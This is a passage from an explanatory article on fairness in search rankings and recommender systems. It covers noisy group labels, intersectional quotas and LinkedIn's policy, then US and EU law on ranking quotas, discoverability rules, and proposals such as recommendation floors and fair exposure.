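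Those factors make the guarantee very weak for lists of ordinary length. With two groups, 25 places and 95 percent certainty, the published formula gives a permitted excess of more than 2,500 percent, so even an all-male list would satisfy the guarantee. Such a list would fail only at roughly 70,000 places or more. In the experiments, the slack was at most about 1.4 percent at the 25th place for an equal split, far below what the proof requires. The case for using the method on real pages therefore depends on the experiments, not the proof.

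One test with artificial data measured balance on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfectly balanced. In the data, 40 percent of the people labelled as minority belonged to the majority, and 10 percent of those labelled as majority belonged to the minority. Ranking without any constraint scored about 0.75. Three existing fairness methods, including LinkedIn's DetGreedy, scored 0.68 or less when set to produce a nearly equal split, so enforcing the quota with these labels gave less balanced results than using no constraint. A new method scored 0.81 and kept at least 98 percent of the best possible usefulness.

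The proof assumes that the probabilities are correct and that errors for different people are independent. A photo classifier that often misreads one group in poor lighting would break both assumptions. The method still did best on Google image results for occupations, where the probabilities were badly off. Among pictures that the software gave a 25 to 50 percent chance of showing a man, more than 75 percent did. This is encouraging, but the method isn't designed to handle every kind of error, such as people misreporting their group on purpose.

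### Combinations that quotas miss

Even with perfect labels, a list can meet its quotas and still leave out a group. A list of ten people that must include five women and two Black people could meet both quotas without including any Black women.

| | White | Black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Women | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 10 |

A list can meet a gender quota and a race quota without including any Black women. If this happens in every search, Black women get no exposure, even though separate reports on gender and race show that both quotas were met.

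One remedy is to set a target for each combination of race and gender. Mehrotra and Vishnoi tried this on data about 3,251 chess players, aiming for equal numbers of White men, White women, non-White men and non-White women. Their method scored 0.67 for balance, compared with about 0.61 for the three existing methods. All four did better than ranking without a constraint, so the quotas improved balance here despite inaccurate labels. But a score of 0.67 still leaves a considerable imbalance, and the estimated probabilities were poor. Of the players to whom the software gave a more than 75 percent probability of being non-White men, only 31 percent were.

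Each added characteristic makes this harder. Two genders, four racial categories and three age bands make 24 groups, about one for each place on a page of 25 results. Under LinkedIn's rule, which rounds minimums down, a group with a 3 percent target has no guaranteed place on that page. A running total over many searches suits such small groups better.

Label errors also compound when a study combines gender and race. In the LinkedIn audit, labels were 95 percent accurate for gender and 72 percent accurate for two racial categories. At those rates, both labels would be correct for only 68 percent of people if the errors are independent.

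### Films, invented groups and few live users

In a survey published in April 2023, Deldjoo and colleagues reviewed 157 papers on fairness in recommenders. More than a third used MovieLens film ratings, although some versions of that data don't include sensitive characteristics. Only 16 considered a system that changes over time. Among 83 technical papers, six involved people in the experiments and three reported field tests, one of which was LinkedIn's.

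The survey searched a computer science library for titles containing words such as "fair" and "bias", so it probably missed some company experiments described in other terms. Several of the live tests on video platforms and at Pinterest became public after the survey, so its exact proportions are out of date. Offline testing is still the norm, however. Rampisela says most research on the subject relies on it, and the 2026 study of Pareto frontiers used six public datasets, including two from MovieLens and one of ratings for 100 jokes.

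Many papers also use groups that nobody has shown to be disadvantaged, such as items in different price ranges or films with few ratings. Researchers often set the boundary between "popular" and "unpopular" themselves, and Deldjoo and colleagues found no paper that checked whether groups calculated in this way were reliable. Tests on these groups can show that an algorithm moves exposure from one group to another, but they are much weaker evidence that it would help female musicians or Black job seekers, whose low exposure may have different causes.

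Deldjoo and colleagues also describe a 2022 experiment on job recommendations in which an algorithm made the results fairer without lowering measured accuracy. Participants who saw both versions preferred the original.

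## May platforms do this, and can they be made to?

Setting a target share for women means ranking some people partly by their gender. In hiring, this can count as discrimination even when it is meant to correct an unfair gap. Some governments want certain content to be easier to find, but their laws mostly regulate what a service offers or discloses and let the company decide how to divide exposure.

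### Equality and equity at LinkedIn

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, in their 2023 account of LinkedIn's policy, imagine a recruiter whose search finds 80 men and 20 women. Under a principle of equality, the system should predict qualifications as accurately for women as for men, whatever mix results. Under equity, the company should also ask what kept women out of the pool and whether the requirements are too narrow. It might then show more than 20 percent women, which would mean treating candidates differently because of their gender.

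By default, LinkedIn requires its models to meet the equality standard, which it defines as predictive parity. It leaves equity to product design, for example through prompts that suggest a wider search. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues count the 2018 re-ranking as an equity measure. In their example, it would put 16 men and four women on each of five pages. Women would still make up 20 percent of the list, but a man could move from the first page to the second because of his gender.

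This division has practical reasons, since equity decisions require research on users and close oversight, and a rule built into a model can go out of date unnoticed. But a candidate who drops to the second page loses the same exposure whether an engineer changed the model or a designer added a rule afterwards.

Equal treatment can also require data on gender, as LinkedIn found with "People Also Viewed", a feature that recommends further profiles to someone looking at a member's page. Women formed more connections than men to whom the model had given the same score, so the model was underrating women. If 50 percent of men and 60 percent of women with a score of 0.50 form a connection, raising those women's score to 0.60 corrects a mistake, whereas a quota can move women up even when the predictions are right. LinkedIn first looked for a correction that didn't use gender, but eventually chose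 one that did.

Some qualified people may also get low scores because their group has rarely used the site. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues suggest finding them by using perhaps 5 percent of sessions to try out candidates the system has little data about. This raises a group's exposure only if the system had underestimated its members.

### Job rankings in US law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on discrimination at work, prohibits both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. If a ranking ignores gender but puts most women near the bottom, the platform risks a disparate impact claim, and using a quota to move them up risks a disparate treatment claim.

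The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII against private employers, has taken a strict position on quotas. Its flyer *What to Do If You Experience Discrimination Related to DEI at Work* (2025) describes "balancing" a workforce by race or sex as unlawful. The decisions it covers include whom to interview and whom to include on candidate lists. The law firm Seyfarth warns that this could affect employers who require a minimum number of candidates from particular groups.

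LinkedIn's quota does something similar, but Title VII applies to it less clearly, because LinkedIn only orders the search results and the recruiter chooses whom to interview. Title VII also covers employment agencies, so whether it covers LinkedIn depends largely on whether a site that sells a search tool counts as one.

A 1991 amendment adds another risk because it bans adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, or otherwise altering their results, on the basis of race or sex when selecting or referring candidates. If a relevance score counts as such a test, subtracting points from every man would be hard to defend. A quota that reorders the candidates without changing their scores might also count as altering the results.

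The EEOC's 1979 guidelines gave employers some protection for voluntary plans that took race or sex into account to improve opportunities for minorities and women. The EEOC (2026) voted in June to rescind the guidelines, arguing that they conflicted with Title VII and later Supreme Court decisions. The change took effect on 6 July, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidance for Employers* (2026).

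However, an agency can't overturn court decisions. Two Supreme Court rulings that allowed certain voluntary plans, *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson* (1987), still stand, according to J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026). The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell nevertheless advises employers to review any programme that considers protected characteristics. It also notes the unanimous 2025 ruling in *Ames* that Title VII sets the same standard of evidence for majority and minority plaintiffs. A man who lost a place to a quota would therefore not need stronger evidence than a woman making the same kind of claim.

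The federal government has been reducing the pressure to correct unintended gaps. By October 2026, the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines on disparate impact, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Withdrawing the guidelines wouldn't remove disparate impact from the statute, so workers could still sue.

Colorado, by contrast, had planned to require companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination under its 2024 AI law, but the AI company xAI sued in April 2026 and the federal government sought to join the case. The Justice Department (2026) argued that a duty to prevent unintended disparities violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It also objected to the law's exemption for efforts to increase diversity. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the exemption as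 covering systems whose sole purpose is to expand a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity. A ranking quota might not have qualified anyway, because it reorders an existing pool.

Colorado replaced its AI Act in May, before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new version drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. From January 2027, companies must instead meet transparency, documentation and consumer-rights requirements when automated tools materially influence important decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Those requirements could help a rejected applicant find out that software played a part, but they don't set exposure targets.

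A US recruiting site therefore takes less legal risk if it uses gender to measure a gap and then makes a change that applies to everyone. It could drop an unnecessary requirement or stop rewarding a behaviour that has little to do with the job. Even this isn't entirely safe, because the EEOC's test is whether sex motivated a decision "in whole or in part". Title VII concerns employment, so it doesn't prevent a music service from recommending more songs by women.

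### Job rankings in EU law

EU law leaves somewhat more room for quotas at an early stage of hiring. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in fields where women were underrepresented. In *Badeck* (2000), it accepted a rule that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in such fields. A place on a recruiter's first page of search results is closer to an interview than to a job, which helps the case for allowing a quota. But both rulings concerned public employers, so they are only a rough guide for a website.

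Race is harder to use than gender. The EU's data protection law puts racial and ethnic origin, but not gender, in a special category of data that companies may process only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent.

### Rules about what people can find

The EU's audiovisual directive requires on-demand video services to fill at least 30 percent of their catalogues with European works and to give these works prominence. The catalogue share is easy to count but is a poor measure of exposure. Suppose a service has 300 European titles and 700 others, and the European titles get 10 percent of the places in its recommendations. The service meets the quota, but the average European title gets about a quarter as many places as the average title from elsewhere.

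The prominence requirement could narrow that gap, but it has no fixed minimum. The directive's preamble gives examples such as a section for European works that users can reach from the home page, a search option, or a minimum share of the titles promoted in banners. A service could therefore meet the requirement with a section that few people open. Only the banner share sets a target for promotional space, and it doesn't cover the personal recommendations below the banner.

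Canada's Online Streaming Act also addresses prominence by allowing the broadcasting regulator to set conditions on how services present Canadian programmes and help people find them. The regulator can't require a specific algorithm or source code, but it seems able to specify a result and let the company choose the method. To check the result, it would need data on what people were shown.

Quebec's law on the discoverability of French-language cultural content lets the provincial government regulate how much of this content services offer and how easy it is to find. As with the European rule, the effect on exposure depends on the recommender. In simulations, some recommenders gradually showed less local music even though the catalogue stayed the same.

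The EU's Digital Services Act regulates recommender systems directly but sets no target shares. Platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations. The largest must also offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling users. They must assess and reduce the risks their systems pose, including risks to fundamental rights and elections, and changing the recommender is one way to do so.

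An option without profiling doesn't necessarily divide exposure more evenly. In Spotify's podcast experiment, bestseller lists concentrated plays more than personal picks did. Compliance is also in doubt. EDRi's *How recommender algorithms threaten election integrity* (2026) describes a study by the Romanian digital rights group ApTI of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok during Romania's 2025 presidential election. ApTI found cases in which the platforms' distribution of political content broke national electoral law or EU rules such as the Digital Services Act.

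The EU's Digital Markets Act comes closest to a rule about exposure for competing providers. It prohibits the largest platforms from favouring their own products in rankings. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) explains that the act restricts certain practices without regulating the power to recommend itself. A shop that ranked its own headphones above better ones from rivals could break the rule, but the rule wouldn't help a small headphone maker that always ranked below a large one. The rule is also hard to enforce, because sellers often can't tell whether a competitor ranks higher because it is more relevant, has paid or belongs to the platform.

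### A guaranteed audience for political posts

*Democracy Needs Reach* (Brown, 2026) proposes a much stronger duty. Brown starts from the idea that equal votes don't make people political equals if some have far greater means of influencing how others vote. These means include money and free time, and Brown adds reach, the capacity to be heard. Attention on social media is very unequal. In one Twitter study Brown cites, the top 1 percent of users got more attention than everyone else combined.

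Ideally, two people who are equally keen to be heard and whose posts would interest others equally would have the same chance of reaching an audience. But a platform often can't tell whether a post failed because people disliked it or because they never saw it. Brown therefore wants platforms to give little-seen speakers the benefit of the doubt through a "recommendation floor".

Brown imagines a platform where the median user gets fewer than 500 impressions a week across all their political posts. The platform would guarantee each user 500 impressions per post for up to ten political posts a week, or up to 5,000 impressions in total. It would choose the audience by interest and location, so a post about bike lanes in Tokyo would go to people there who follow local politics or cycling.

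Brown says this would multiply each user's opportunity tenfold, but that is true only for someone who posts ten times. A nurse with time for one post would be guaranteed 500 impressions, while someone with more free time could get 5,000. Unequal free time is one of the injustices Brown wants to correct, so a weekly guarantee per person rather than per post would fit the argument better.

Total attention also limits the guarantee. If everyone uses the platform equally, the number of guaranteed posts in each person's feed depends on how many people claim the full amount.

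| Users who post ten political posts a week | Guaranteed posts in each user's feed per day |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 7 |
| 10 percent | 71 |
| 100 percent | 714 |

Some of these posts would have appeared anyway, but a floor of this size still works only if most people don't use it, which is a difficulty for a right that everyone is supposed to have. Brown offers the numbers as an illustration and calls for platform data and simulations to set the actual values.

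To prevent spam, Brown would verify that each account belongs to a different person, remove posts that break the platform's rules, and give no guarantee beyond the weekly limit. These measures would make fake accounts less useful, but they wouldn't stop a campaign from asking 1,000 real supporters to post the same ten messages, which would bring it five million guaranteed impressions a week. A platform could refuse to count near-identical posts, but it would then have to distinguish a coordinated campaign from many people who agree.

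Brown expects most political posts to qualify, citing Snapchat's estimate that only 4 in 10,000 views in early 2022 were of content that broke its rules. That figure is weak support because it leaves out posts that moderators removed before anyone saw them, and a floor would encourage people to submit more of them.

Another objection is that users should be free to choose what they read. Brown replies that they could still scroll past a post or block its author, and that engagement-based feeds already show them things they never asked for. Brown accepts that some users would find the extra posts inconvenient but considers this a smaller harm than shutting people out of political debate.

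Others object that platforms are private property. Brown answers that owners' rights depend on what a space is for. People may choose whom to admit to their living rooms, but a café owner can't exclude customers by race, and Brown argues that large platforms now serve as public squares. Smaller sites are a poor substitute for them, as a remote park is for the busiest square in town. Another objection is that floors could cost platforms and influencers money. Brown replies that health labels on cigarettes also hurt a business.

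Brown also considers directly boosting posts by groups such as women, but worries that this would encourage false claims about identity, intrude on privacy and break some countries' discrimination laws. A floor avoids these problems because it guarantees everyone the same minimum, but for that reason it may also leave gaps between groups untouched. If women typically get 6,000 impressions a week and men 10,000, a floor of 5,000 would do little to narrow the gap.

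### Showing both groups both sides

A different proposal would balance the views people see rather than the audiences speakers get. *Online Platforms and the Fair Exposure Problem under Homophily* (Schoeffer, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) is inspired by the Fairness Doctrine, a former US policy that required broadcasters to present opposing views on important public issues.

Their model has two groups of users and two articles, one aligned with each group. The platform decides who first sees which article. If someone likes an article, it passes to another user, usually in the same group. The platform tries to get as many likes as possible, and without a constraint it always starts by showing everyone in a group the same article.

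The constraint requires the two groups' total likes for their own side's article to be within a set ratio of each other, and likewise their total likes for the opposing side's article. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that this only partly solves the problem. One group may start with a mixture of both articles while everyone in the other group gets a single article, possibly the one they like less. In a referendum, for example, one side's voters could see both arguments while the other side's voters saw only one.

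The constraint can fail even when it treats the groups identically. Suppose the groups are the same size, people like their own side's article half the time and the opposing one a fifth of the time, and 80 percent of shares stay within the group. If the platform starts by showing everyone their own side's article, the results after two rounds are as follows.

| | Likes for own side's article | Likes for opposing article |
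|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Group B | 0.35 | 0.01 |

Both ratios are exactly 1, so the platform meets even the strictest version of the constraint, even though 97 percent of each group's likes are for its own side. A rule meant to ensure a mixture would need to set a minimum for opposing views within each group.

Schoeffer and colleagues also ran simulations based on Facebook data. The platform lost few clicks in most runs, perhaps partly because the constraint made no significant difference to the gap in exposure between the two articles. The researchers also warn that more balance isn't always better, citing an experiment in which seeing opposing views made people more polarised.

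### Free speech and state control

In the United States, a law imposing either proposal would face a First Amendment challenge. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that limited content moderation but left open whether platforms express themselves through recommendation algorithms. In a later case about TikTok, a lower-court judge read the majority opinion as implying that they do. If that reading is right, a law that dictates what a platform recommends restricts the platform's speech.

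One reply is that companies often invoke free speech for purposes that have little to do with expression. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of airlines that didn't want to display the full price of a ticket. A feed that only predicts clicks may be no more an expression of opinion than a price list is. This reply is less convincing when a platform deliberately promotes or demotes certain views.

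*Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* also raises the possibility that democracy requires a fair chance to be heard in society as a whole, not on every platform. If so, governments could support other outlets instead of regulating feeds. Brown would welcome public funding for smaller platforms but thinks people without money or connections need access to the large ones in the meantime.

The danger of state influence is harder to address, and Brown doesn't discuss it. Officials wouldn't have to choose between opinions, because a floor gives every viewpoint the same minimum, but somebody must decide which posts count as political. Brown suggests using labels from users and platforms' existing categories, such as Meta's, which covers governments, elections and social topics. A government that could change the definition might include elections but exclude complaints about the police. It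 could also press platforms to tighten their moderation rules, since posts that break them lose the guaranteed minimum.

The fair exposure proposal gives officials more power, because somebody has to decide what the two sides are. A rule written for two sides doesn't fit a debate between five parties, and it doesn't protect the views it leaves out. Schoeffer and colleagues would also exempt some content, such as disinformation and hate speech, which requires further judgements about who deserves to be heard.

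A platform that adopted a floor voluntarily would avoid the First Amendment problem and much of the risk of state control. Brown doubts that companies will adopt one out of concern for democracy and thinks regulation may be necessary.
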